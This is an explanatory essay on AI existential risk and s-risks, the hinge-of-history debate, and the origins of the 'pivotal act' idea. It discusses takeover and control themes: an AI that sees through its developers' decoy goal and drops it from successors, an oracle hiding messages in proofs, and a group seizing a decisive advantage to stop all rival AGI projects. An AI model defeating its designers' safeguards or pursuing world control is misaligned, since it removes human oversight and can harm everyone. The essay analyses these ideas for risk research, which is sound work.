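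A milder near miss may be more realistic. An AI might try to fill the universe with happy minds but get the design slightly wrong, so that they suffer from depression or other mental illness. This would produce much less suffering than a reversal, because the AI would not be trying to cause it.

It does not follow that a nearly aligned AI is a worse gamble than an indifferent one. Let e be the chance of a reversal. With the scores in the table, the expected value of trying to align the AI is

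100 × (1 − e) − 100 × e = 100 − 200e.

This is better than the paperclip maximiser's zero unless a reversal is more likely than not. But if the worst future is a million times as bad as the best one is good, the attempt is worse than zero once e exceeds about one in a million. Tomasik reached the same threshold by assuming that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering physically possible. An AI that opposes suffering can remove at most that millionth, whereas a reversed one would create nearly all the rest. He called this calculation simplistic and drew no overall conclusion from it.

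An indifferent AI might also cause a great deal of suffering. Tomasik pointed out that a paperclip maximiser would need science and industry, and might experiment on sentient creatures or build sentient robots to run its factories. A slightly misaligned AI might avoid the worst forms of agony. He therefore left open which kind of AI carries the greater total risk. He claimed more narrowly that the risk of a near miss is practically zero if nobody works on alignment, zero if the work succeeds perfectly, and highest somewhere in between. More alignment research could therefore raise or lower that risk.

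### Keeping a distance from the worst

Arbital proposes that developers keep an AI's design far from any design that would produce a hyperexistential catastrophe. The distance is roughly the number of simple mistakes that separate the two designs. An AI that maximizes V is only one mistake away, because a flipped sign would make it minimize V instead. Even if the sign never flips, the AI contains a description of the worst possible future, and someone could extort the AI by threatening to bring that future about.

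An obvious remedy is for the developers to add a decoy, a second term W that ranks a piece of paper bearing a certain meaningless number as the worst thing in the universe. If the sign of V + W flips, the AI covers the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than paperclips. Arbital rejects this remedy because the AI could follow the developers' reasoning. It would see that the only reason anyone has to produce the paper is that its own goal forbids it, and it would leave W out of any successor it built. A better decoy would be something harmless that happens occasionally anyway, but the developers would have to give it little enough weight that the AI did not spend all its effort preventing it.

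Arbital's preferred solution is to have an early AGI carry out limited tasks, without a complete account of human values, and avoid every large side effect that its operators have not approved. If people train it with labelled examples, they should give death and anything worse the same label, "bad". Reversing its goal would then not direct it towards torture, because the goal does not distinguish torture from other bad outcomes.

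Readers pointed out drawbacks of this solution in comments on the page. One observed that an AI with no notion of a fate worse than death would be indifferent if it had to choose between extinction and hell. Another doubted that a machine could learn what people value without learning what they hate, because valuing freedom from pain means comparing it with pain. According to the page itself, simple errors might lead even an AI trained on the single label to the full V.

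Developers can keep an AI's design well clear of the hells, but with ordinary existential catastrophes such as extinction, they can only try to prevent the errors that lead there. According to Arbital, any AI powerful enough for a pivotal act is close to one that would destroy the world, because removing its internal limits would turn it into one. Most simple goals would lead to everyone's death if pursued without limit, while very few would lead to a hell.

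### Whether an s-risk is an existential risk

LessWrong's *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)* classes s-risks as existential risks under Bostrom's original definition, since a future full of suffering drastically curtails humanity's potential. Althaus and Gloor gave a counterexample in which some event adds 10^25 unhappy people to a future with 10^35 happy ones. The victims would outnumber all the people who have lived so far by about a hundred trillion to one, so this is an s-risk. But there would be ten billion happy people for each victim, so humanity would have lost hardly any of its potential.

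The two terms can also differ over duration. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) describes a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in torment. The sadist dies, the victims have no descendants, and from 2200 everything is as it would have been otherwise. With enough victims, this could reduce the expected value of the future by as much as extinction would. Greaves calls the case unrealistic and suggests that one may still want to exclude it from the definition of existential catastrophe, because the dangers that worry people in practice are permanent.

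S-risks and existential risks therefore overlap, but neither category contains the other. On the EA Forum, the term "hellish existential catastrophe" refers to part of this overlap, a catastrophe that both destroys humanity's long-term potential and creates negative value on an astronomical scale.

### Weighing suffering against happiness

The disagreement about priorities is mostly moral. On a symmetrical view, such as classical utilitarianism, 10^20 happy lives are as good as 10^20 miserable lives are bad. Sotala and Gloor note that a classical utilitarian could accept astronomical suffering if even more happiness were impossible without it. People make similar trade-offs in many ordinary choices. For example, parents have children knowing that every child will suffer at times, and few people think this wrong. There is also an empirical reason for optimism, since a future civilisation would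 bring about very good outcomes on purpose, while very bad ones require things to go wrong in particular ways.

Suffering-focused views give more weight to preventing misery than to creating happiness. Some of their supporters hold that no amount of pleasure for one person can make up for the torture of another. Others think it important to make people happy, but not to create additional happy people. They see no wrong to anyone in leaving a planet empty, but think that creating someone whose life will be miserable wrongs that person. Sotala and Gloor acknowledge that philosophers have struggled to turn this idea into an acceptable theory. A third view, found in Buddhism and Epicureanism, holds that happiness is simply the absence of suffering, so creating more happiness is valuable only if it relieves someone's suffering.

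Both positions have uncomfortable implications. On the symmetrical view, any number of people in torment is acceptable if enough others are happy. The strictest suffering-focused view implies that an empty universe is better than one with 10^35 happy people and a single victim of torture.

Most people fall in between, and Althaus and Gloor express the difference as an exchange rate, the amount of happiness needed to make up for a unit of suffering. By a person's own values, preventing extinction is good only if the future's expected ratio of happiness to suffering is above that person's rate. If the expected ratio is 1,000 to 1, someone with a rate of 1 should want humanity to survive, but someone with a rate of 10,000 should not. Some prominent effective altruists had estimated the ratio at a million to one. Althaus and Gloor thought this was much too high, though they agreed the ratio was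 probably above one.

They still urged people on both sides to cooperate, and Sotala and Gloor recommended looking for measures that reduce one danger without increasing the other. A pivotal act that prevented extinction might fail this test, because it could preserve a future with a great deal of suffering.

### Five outcomes compared

The table below applies these terms and "astronomically significant event" to five outcomes. An astronomically significant event is anything, good or bad, that makes a large difference a billion years later. Greaves would count a dictatorship as an existential catastrophe even if it had about a 1% chance of being overthrown. In the last outcome, taken from LessWrong's page on pivotal acts, robotic cars malfunction all at once and run people over, and humanity buries its dead and moves on.

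| Outcome | Existential catastrophe? | Astronomical suffering (an s-risk come true)? | Hyperexistential catastrophe? | Astronomically significant event? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction with nothing after it | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A universe of paperclips | Yes | Only if the AI creates minds that suffer on a vast scale | No, unless such suffering makes it worse than plain paperclips | Yes |
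| A permanent dictatorship | Yes, if it destroys most of humanity's potential | Only if it causes suffering on a vast scale | Only if it is worse than extinction | Yes |
| Astronomical suffering | Usually, but not if far greater happiness outweighs it, and arguably not if it is brief | Yes | Only if the outcome as a whole is worse than extinction | Yes, if it lasts or has large lasting effects |
| A robotic-car disaster from which humanity recovers | No | No | No | No |

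## 2011 to 2026: challenges to the astronomical stakes and to the idea of a decisive period

Derek Parfit, whose comparison of two nuclear wars Bostrom borrowed, wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important ever. In *On What Matters* (2011) he wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", because science is giving people the power to transform their surroundings and themselves. He thought that if people act wisely for a few centuries, humanity will get through its most dangerous and decisive period and can then spread through the galaxy.

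Parfit hardly argued for this claim. Bostrom's estimates of future lives do not establish it either, because they show how much could be lost but not how much anyone can do about it. The idea of a pivotal act requires both a vast future and a moment when one act could settle how that future goes.

### Whether this is the hinge

In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill described two pictures of history that might support Parfit's claim. One is the "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan, in which people have the technology to destroy themselves but not yet the wisdom to avoid it, and the danger later passes. The other is value lock-in, which MacAskill associated with Bostrom and Yudkowsky. On this picture, somebody will soon invent a technology, probably AI more intelligent than people, that lets whoever controls it impose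 their values on the rest of history.

MacAskill asked whether altruists should spend their money now or save it for their successors, so he measured the importance of a time by how much expected good a person could do then by spending a given amount directly. Money that earns 5% a year above inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, and a 200-year delay loses almost nothing if civilisation lasts for billions of years. Altruists should therefore save, unless the present offers far better opportunities than later times will.

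He thought this unlikely, first because of the number of people still to come. Before looking at any evidence, people should treat themselves as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If there will be 10^24 people, the chance of being among the million most influential is

10^6 / 10^24 = 10^−18.

Even with only 10^14 people, the chance is one in 100 million. Raising it to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. For a good medical trial with a conventionally significant result, that ratio is about three. MacAskill doubted that informal arguments about AI could be so much stronger as evidence.

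Strong evidence sometimes overcomes tiny probabilities. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet one look at the cards is enough to believe it. But somebody who deals the cards in perfect order, suit by suit, should suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thought that people who conclude they are at the centre of history should also suspect their own reasoning, because they notice current events more easily than distant ones and some of them want the world to take extinction more seriously. He cited Li Si, a philosopher of the Qin dynasty, who urged his ruler to conquer the feudal lords because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

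MacAskill's second argument was that he expected our successors to know more than we do, so they should be able to spend our money better. A well-educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves, regarded slavery as natural and had no idea how large the future might be. That person would have done better to pass money on to us than to spend it on what seemed best at the time.

MacAskill conceded that the present is unusual. Everyone lives on one planet, where a single person or group can influence the whole of civilisation, and the economy is growing rapidly. Such growth cannot last long, because after 10,000 years at 2% a year the economy would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. People are also most likely to discover a decisive technology during this brief period of rapid growth. MacAskill concluded that the most influential people may well live within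 the next few thousand years, but he saw little reason to think that they are alive now.

Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replied that MacAskill had changed the claim by adding the assumption of a vast future. People who knew that humanity would last for billions of years would have no reason to worry about extinction this century, whereas Parfit meant that survival was in doubt. If the number of future people is uncertain, the prior chance of being among the million most influential is the average of 1/N over all possible futures, where N is the number of future people in millions. Short futures dominate this average.

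Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. If so, each person has a 1 in 7,700 chance of being among the million most influential, which alone contributes 1 in 77,000 to the prior. This is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's 10^−18, but it is still small, partly because the test covers only a million individuals. For generations, the same 10% chance gives a prior of at least 10% that this one is the most influential of those remaining, because if it is the last, it is the only one remaining.

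However, all the extra probability comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out. If humanity lasts for a billion years, the prior chance that this generation is the decisive one is as small as MacAskill thought. Anyone who expects an act this century to secure that long future still needs strong evidence that AI, or some other danger, makes this century different.

Mogensen also objected to the argument from growing knowledge. Even if people can do more good by spending than they could in 1600, they may also be able to do more good by investing. If the two have risen together and always been equal, the trend is no reason to save. Saving also makes sense only if people survive to use the money, so a fund that matures in 200 years is useless if an AGI kills everyone in 20.

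### High risk and a short future

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that a high existential risk can make work on reducing it less valuable, although people who think the risk is high usually see that as a reason to do the work. He accepted expected value reasoning and the moral importance of future people for the sake of argument, so that his opponents could not dismiss his conclusion by rejecting his ethics.

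Let v be the value of a century of human life, and let r be the chance of extinction in each century. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − r, two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. If a century counts only when humanity survives it, the expected value of the future is

V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …].

Multiplying both sides by 1 − r gives the same series without its first term, so (1 − r)V = V − v(1 − r). Rearranging gives

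V = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth four times as much as one century (0.8/0.2). At 0.1%, it is worth 999 times as much.

Now suppose that somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without affecting later centuries. Every term in the series contains one factor for surviving the present century, and only that factor changes. The new value is v[1 − (1 − f)r]/r, and the gain is

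v[1 − (1 − f)r]/r − v(1 − r)/r = v × fr/r = fv.

Halving this century's risk raises the value of the future from 4v to 4.5v if the risk is 20% per century, and from 49v to 49.5v if it is 2%. The gain is half a century's worth of value in both cases, and removing this century's risk completely would add only one century's worth. A higher risk means more danger to remove this century but less future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly.

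Bostrom judged that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. In Thorstad's model, cutting a century's risk from 20% to 19% is worth only 5% of the value of a century, or five years. The figures differ so much because Bostrom assumed that humanity has to survive the risk only once and then has its resources for a billion years. Thorstad's model repeats the 20% risk every century, which gives humanity about a one in five billion chance of surviving a hundred centuries.

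Later centuries might be better or more populous than this one. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, if the value of a century grows in different ways:

| Growth in the value of a century | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| In proportion to time | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| With the square of time | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
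| With the cube of time | 60.5v | 73,505v | about 75 million v |

One would expect growth with the cube of time if settlers spread through space in all directions at a constant speed. Thorstad doubted that humanity would expand so single-mindedly, and pointed out that the settlers would have to start soon to make much difference. In every row that includes growth, a higher risk makes the reduction less valuable. Cutting the risk in all future centuries doesn't help much either. If the risk starts at 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in every century is worth five-ninths of a century, and cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries.

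### If the danger passes

The result changes greatly if the risk stays at r for N centuries and then falls to a much lower level, q. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − q)/q.

The first part is the value gained during the dangerous centuries, which never exceeds fv. The second is the fall in this century's risk, fr, multiplied by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future that follows. The next table again uses a 10% cut in a 20% risk:

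| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

The paper's text puts the value at 160 centuries when two dangerous centuries are followed by a 0.1% risk, but its formula gives 16. Either way, the value is large only if the danger is short and followed by great safety. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same daily chance for a year. The first should spend a great deal on staying alive, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and should try to enjoy the time left.

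He examined three reasons to expect the risk to fall, and found none of them sufficient:

- *Wisdom.* Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would mature. Thorstad replied that they had not explained how this would reduce the risk enough. For example, nations might unite and consider everybody's safety instead of only their own citizens'. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so unity would give such a country at most twenty times as much reason to act.
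- *Wealth.* Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that richer societies gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objected that technology causes the main dangers, not consumption, and that safety research can create new ones. A device for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it. Nor will countries necessarily spend what they should, because each would like the others to pay.
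- *Space.* Settlements on other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord put all natural existential risk at one in ten thousand over the next century, against a total of one in six. A few people on Mars would be little protection against a hostile superintelligence.

Thorstad left out a fourth possibility, that AI itself might end the danger, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. A pivotal act would work in roughly this way. MIRI hopes to end the acute risk period, the time during which somebody could destroy the world by building a misaligned AGI. That hope also depends on the danger being temporary, or at least on somebody being able to make it so.

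His argument weakens the case for a plan of that kind much less than the case for a plan to reduce the risk slightly. Suppose that without intervention the risk will stay at 20% forever, so the future is worth 4v. If an intervention lowers the risk to 0.1% from the next century onwards, the future is worth 0.8 × (v + 999v), or 800v. If it lowers the risk to one in a million, the future is worth 800,000v.

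Preventing a misaligned AGI would not by itself lower the risk that far. Ord attributed almost two-thirds of his one-in-six total to misaligned AI. If the rest, roughly 6%, recurred in every century, eliminating the risk from AI would raise the expected future from five centuries to about sixteen. To secure an astronomical future, somebody would also have to reduce the other risks, such as engineered diseases, and keep them low, perhaps with the help of an aligned AI.

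A defender of astronomical stakes can reply that the stakes can be astronomical even if a time of perils is unlikely. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk per century stays at 20% forever, and a 1% chance that it falls to one in a million after two centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v in the first case and about 16,000v in the second, which averages to about 160v. To rebut this with evidence alone, Thorstad would have to show that such a fall in risk is extremely improbable, and his objections to the three arguments do not establish that. However, the defender's reply depends on a small chance of an enormous gain.

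### Predicting the far future

Even if the future is long, people may not know how to improve it. Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on their actions' effects on the far future. Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, considered the objection that these effects are too hard to predict. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' forecasts fell towards chance after about five years, and nobody has a comparable record for forecasts over thousands of years.

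Tarsney thought that ignorance, more than lack of power, makes it hard to put civilisation on a good course. Somebody who knew the true chances of every consequence could write a book of instructions for doing so, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade influential people to follow it.

He compared two uses of a million dollars. A public health programme in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. The alternative is to spend the money on preventing existential catastrophe. For this, he assumed that if humanity devoted all its labour to surviving the next thousand years, it would raise its chance of doing so by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, out of about 10^16 that humanity will work in that time, so it raises the chance by

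p = 0.01 × 20,000 / 10^16 = 2 × 10^−14.

Tarsney called this a very conservative estimate. The benefit may not last, because a later catastrophe could destroy civilisation anyway, or another intelligent species might arise where humanity had died out. If such events happen at a constant rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). The expected benefit is p times the sum of civilisation's value in each future year, with each year's value multiplied by e^(−rt), which discounts the far future. In Tarsney's main model, the value grows roughly with the cube of time as settlers reach more stars.

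A simplified calculation shows how much depends on r. If ten billion people live on Earth and nobody ever leaves, the million dollars provides 0.0002/r years of healthy life, which exceeds 10,000 only if r is below one in fifty million. If settlers instead spread at a tenth of the speed of light through a galaxy of 100 billion stars, with 300 million people around each, preventing catastrophe does more good as long as r is below about one in ten thousand. At Thorstad's 20% per century, or about 0.2% a year, the million dollars provides less than one year of healthy life.

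The best answer to the worry about prediction is that some differences last even if nobody can foresee the details. We can expect an extinct humanity to stay extinct without knowing the politics of the year 5000. It is harder to predict whether a reform will last, because later governments can repeal it. Tarsney concluded that the case for longtermism looks robust for those who simply maximize expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends heavily on tiny probabilities of astronomical gains. In the simplified calculation, a 1% chance that r is one in a hundred thousand is worth more than a million years of healthy life, over a hundred times what the health programme provides.

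### Fanaticism

Philosophers use "fanaticism" to mean preferring even the smallest chance of a good enough outcome to a certain but modest benefit. Tarsney estimates that the million dollars has about a one in fifty trillion chance of preventing extinction. Spending it that way means giving up the 333 lives that the health programme would save. By the same reasoning, people should give their savings to a stranger who promises a large enough miracle.

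The seemingly obvious solution of ignoring probabilities below some limit has odd consequences of its own. Someone certain to save one life could exchange that certainty for a 99 per cent chance of saving ten. Most people would accept, and it is hard to see why they should refuse further exchanges that each reduce the chance by one per cent of its present value and multiply the number of lives by ten. After 3,000 exchanges, the chance is below one in ten trillion. Somebody who prefers the original certainty to the final gamble must either refuse one of the exchanges, although the chance hardly changes and the number of lives grows tenfold, or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better.

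Another defence is that the tiny probability comes from dividing a large effort into small pieces. A single vote almost never decides an election, but people don't usually treat this as a reason for everyone to stay at home. In Tarsney's example, humanity as a whole could change its chance of survival by a full percentage point. The defence works less well where the whole effort has only a tiny chance of success, or where the danger itself is very improbable.

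Advocates of pivotal acts can largely avoid the charge of chasing minute probabilities if they are right about the facts. Yudkowsky thinks that disaster from AGI is likely, and a successful pivotal act would prevent it, so a group with a one in ten chance of carrying one out would have more than a minute chance of success. If the act also ended most other existential risk, Thorstad's argument would not apply to it either. But both replies depend on a strong claim about the present, that a few people in this century can do what nobody has done before, and MacAskill's low prior counts against that claim.

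### Surviving and flourishing

So far the argument has been about whether humanity will survive, with little attention to how good its future would be. In 2025 MacAskill and his colleagues at the research organisation Forethought published *Better Futures*, a series of essays on the second question. MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, approximate the expected value of the future as

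S × F,

where S is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century, and F is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one, as a share of the best that people could feasibly achieve. In Bostrom's maxipok, only S matters.

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, puts S above 80% and F below 10%. With S = 0.8 and F = 0.1, the future is worth 8% of the best feasible one. Raising S to 100% brings it to 10%, a gain of two points. Raising F to 100% brings it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. In general, the ratio between the two gains is

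S(1 − F) / [(1 − S)F].

The ratio is 361 if S is 95% and F is 5%, and 9,801 if S is 99% and F is 1%. It falls below one if S is lower than F, meaning that humanity is more likely to waste its future by dying out than by living badly. If S is 20% and F is 50%, for example, the ratio is a quarter. Someone as pessimistic about AGI as Yudkowsky would therefore favour work on survival even in this model.

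The 10% figure may seem very low for a future without catastrophe. MacAskill argues that people imagine utopia as their own society with its worst faults removed, and that such a society might be only a small improvement compared with what is possible. In two essays with Fin Moorhouse, he argues that a nearly ideal future is a narrow target and that later generations are unlikely to find it by themselves. Someone who thinks that a free, prosperous and peaceful civilisation would have most of the value available will choose a much higher F, which removes much of the 36-fold difference.

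Nobody can raise F to 100%, so comparing complete solutions is a poor guide to what a particular project could achieve. For small changes from the same starting figures, one percentage point of F is worth as much as eight points of S. Work on the quality of the future is better only if raising F by a point takes less than eight times as much effort as raising S by a point. MacAskill considers the difficulty of making progress the strongest argument against his view. He claims only that the two kinds of work are in the same range of priority, and notes that fewer people work on quality.

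The formula also gives a way to judge a pivotal act that saves humanity but worsens its future. If an act raises S from 50% to 90% but lowers F from 20% to 10%, perhaps because it leaves power in a few hands, the expected value of the future falls from 10% to 9%, even though humanity is much more likely to survive.

### What could fix the future's course

Improving F makes a difference over billions of years only if the improvement lasts. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists several developments, fairly likely within our lifetimes, that might make such changes extremely persistent:

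- institutions whose rules AGI enforces;
- control of the whole world by a small group;
- settlements spread across space;
- beings that never die;
- new kinds of beings, made to order in large numbers;
- techniques that let people permanently change their own natures.

An ordinary dictatorship is vulnerable to the dictator's death, to rebellion and to successors with different ideas. An immortal ruler would remove the danger of death, and AI police that never disobeyed could remove the danger of rebellion. If the ruler could also shape the values of every new being, there might be no one with different ideas to take over. The same methods could protect a good constitution just as well.

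In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that events this century will reduce the variance in the future's value (how widely possible futures differ in value) by about a third. Most of the reduction would come from events other than extinction or the loss of control to AI. This is much closer to Parfit's view than MacAskill's 2020 paper was, although he says he isn't confident that these developments will happen, and his estimate leaves most of the variance to be resolved in later centuries.

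A reader replying on the EA Forum, in *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, accepts that events this century could have lasting effects, but sees no evidence that anyone could predict whether a given intervention would raise the future's expected value. Narrowing the range of possible futures need not raise their average value, since a permanent settlement, for example, might rule out both the best and the worst. This extends Tarsney's worry, because MacAskill has to know which changes would be good as well as which would last. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) grants that the case depends on finding convincing practical measures, and describes its own suggestions as not yet deeply vetted.

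Lock-in also complicates the hope of escaping the time of perils. At a risk of 0.1% per century, humanity can expect to last about a thousand centuries, so whatever keeps the risk that low must work for about that long. Institutions enforced by AGI might last that long, but they could preserve their founders' mistakes too. MacAskill would instead aim for viatopia, his term for a condition in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, and people can still steer towards futures that nobody has yet thought of. Reaching it would require lasting protection against catastrophe while leaving most other decisions open.

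## 2006 to 2017: from one decisive project to the pivotal event

A small group can secure the long-term future only if some task is small enough for the group to carry out and important enough to determine what happens afterwards. Yudkowsky (2006) argued that building the first AI more intelligent than people could be such a task. The argument appears in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in a book edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković.

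### How many people have to cooperate

Yudkowsky sorted plans for reducing a global risk by the number of people who must cooperate. A unanimous strategy requires everyone to take part, so a single group that refuses can defeat it. A majoritarian strategy requires most members of a large group, such as voters or governments. A local strategy requires only enough talent and money in one place. He considered unanimous strategies impossible. Majoritarian ones sometimes work, but they take decades, and they look easier than they are because history books concentrate on the movements that succeeded. Raising a hundred million dollars for one project is hard, he wrote, but far easier than changing the politics of the whole world.

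Which strategies will work depends on what AIs turn out to be able to do, so people cannot simply pick the easiest one. Yudkowsky, who at the time called an aligned AI "Friendly", considered four cases.

| What AIs can do | What the world needs |
|---|---|
| No single AI can cause a catastrophe, and a majority of friendly AIs can contain the unfriendly ones | Most developers build friendly AIs (majoritarian) |
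| No single AI can cause a catastrophe, and one friendly AI, working with human institutions, can hold off the unfriendly ones | Somebody builds a friendly AI (local and easy) |
| The first AI to pass some threshold of intelligence can either destroy humanity or protect it from every later AI | The first developer to pass the threshold builds a friendly AI (local and difficult) |
| One unfriendly AI can destroy humanity, and no friendly AI can stop people from building more | Every developer succeeds, every time (unanimous) |

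In the fourth case humanity is doomed, because if people go on building AIs, somebody will eventually build an unfriendly one. Yudkowsky thought the third case was the most likely. He expected sharp jumps in intelligence, though he admitted he could not calculate their probability. He also thought it safer to prepare for a jump, because if progress turns out to be slow, the techniques for making the first AI friendly will still help everybody else, whereas a plan that relies on slow progress fails completely if the first AI can take over. This comparison leaves out one risk of preparing for the third case. A developer who believes that the first AI will decide everything has a strong reason to hurry and to keep its methods secret.

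The economist Robin Hanson rejected the premise. Hanson (2011), in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, described a debate on whether the first movers in an explosion of machine intelligence would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first movers in farming or industry did. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson thought the shift probably reflected little on him, since contrarians usually gain votes in such debates. The history of industry supports his view, because Britain industrialised first but other countries copied its machines and caught up. Yudkowsky's chapter gives an older precedent, in which *Homo sapiens* was only slightly ahead of the chimpanzees and ended up with all the technology. The two disagree largely about whether a highly intelligent AI would be more like a new machine, which rivals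 can copy, or more like a new species.

*SIAI critique*, a web page about the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now MIRI), raises a different difficulty for local strategies. It argues that individual researchers will have the breakthrough ideas, but wealthy organisations will learn of them and own the computers powerful enough to use them, so a small group with good intentions would lose its lead. The page calls for government regulation, with an agency to monitor AI development, which is a majoritarian strategy in Yudkowsky's terms.

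### Singletons and decisive advantages

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) used the term "singleton" for the kind of world order that a successful first mover might create. A singleton has a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to defeat any threat to its supremacy and to control the most important features of its domain. Examples would include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few rules and otherwise left people alone. Bostrom also counted a moral code that everybody followed and enforced, if it produced coordinated action on a world scale.

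All these arrangements can solve problems of global coordination. In an arms race, for example, every state might prefer that nobody build a new weapon, yet each builds it for fear that the others will. A singleton can ban the weapon and enforce the ban. But the whole of civilisation then depends on one agency. When an ordinary state adopts a ruinous policy, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it, and reformers can point to better examples abroad. None of this helps against a bad singleton, which might also be able to last forever.

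Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because people have organised themselves into larger and larger units, from bands of hunters to nations and international bodies. The trend is less clear than this suggests, since the United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now. Bostrom also suggested that a singleton might arise without a gradual merger, if one group gained a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology and used it to stop everyone else from catching up.

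In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom called a lead large enough for complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage depends on the situation, because a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also require much more than the ability to destroy. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and some people think it could have used them to rule the world. But it had few bombs, and the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of an enormous army and much of its territory.

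A group can hold a decisive strategic advantage without using it, and it can carry out a pivotal act without ruling anybody. For example, researchers who found a way to make people far more intelligent and gave it to everyone might completely change humanity's prospects without gaining any power. The two ideas are most alike when the pivotal act is to prevent something everywhere. A group that could stop every other group on Earth from building an AGI, for as long as it liked, would already have much of the power that defines a singleton.

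### The definition and its guard

Yudkowsky published his definition of "pivotal" on Arbital in 2015. The word was neutral at first, so a "pivotal event" could be either a rescue or the conversion of the galaxy into paperclips. Bad events were called "pivotal catastrophes". Researchers kept needing a short way to talk about winning, so by late 2021 they were using "pivotal" only for good events.

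Besides the billion-year test, Arbital's *Pivotal act* requires the act to upset the current gameboard, either by securing a win or by making one much more likely. The second test is more useful in practice because people can apply it without knowing the outcome a billion years later.

"Pivotal act" is also a guarded term, meaning that its author deliberately defined it narrowly because people will be tempted to stretch it. The temptation comes when a favourite project turns out to matter less than it seemed to. Instead of giving it up, its supporters look for a roundabout way it could still be relevant, and they can usually find one because almost everything affects almost everything else a little.

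The first example on Arbital is an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Its makers do not trust it, so they keep restricting it until it can only prove theorems that people have chosen in advance, within the standard axioms of set theory. Another program checks each proof and then discards it, so that nobody can read a hidden message in it. People learn only that a given theorem is provable. This may well be safe, but nobody knows of a theorem whose provability would save the world. After the oracle has done its work, developers are still in the same race with the same unsolved problem. The oracle might help with alignment by advancing mathematics, but mathematics advances for many other reasons. If somebody found a use for the oracle that changed this situation, MIRI would make it a priority.

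In the second example, a funder who fears that AI will wipe out humanity offers grants for "AI safety". Making a superintelligence safe is frightening work, because a researcher may spend years on it and get nowhere. A paper on self-driving lorries and unemployment is much less risky for the researcher, who knows how to finish it. An applicant might argue that unemployment slows economic growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile to one another, and hostility makes an AI arms race harder to prevent. If each step accounts for 1% of the next, the lorries account for one millionth of the difficulty of preventing an arms race.

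Yudkowsky calls this kind of argument a bait and switch. The danger of extinction makes "AI safety" sound important, and the money then goes to work that shares only the name. Unemployed drivers and factory workers crushed by machines deserve help, but the funder wanted to prevent extinction and has instead paid for research that universities would probably have done anyway.

The third example does count as a pivotal act. An AI understands engineering very well but must not model human minds in detail. Its operators order it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them on a computer. They use the device to copy fifty researchers and run the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. Each copy does a century of work in less than four days. If a rival is six months behind, the copies have 5,000 years to solve alignment before the rival catches up.

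In a calendar year, the fifty copies do as many years of work as 500,000 ordinary researchers. They can also do far more of it in sequence than any number of ordinary researchers could, so someone can find a mistake, think about it for a decade and start again. The act does not settle the outcome, because the copies might still fail, but it replaces hurried research with research that has almost unlimited time. However, experiments on physical equipment would take as long as ever, and fifty people who shared a mistaken assumption could keep it for 5,000 years.

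In 2006 Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that anyone would copy and improve a human mind before somebody built an AI, because scanning a brain in enough detail would take more computing power than building an AI, and probably better brain science. He compared the plan to inflating a living bird to the size of a 747, when it would be easier to build the aeroplane. In the Arbital example, people avoid this problem by building the AI first and letting it do the copying.

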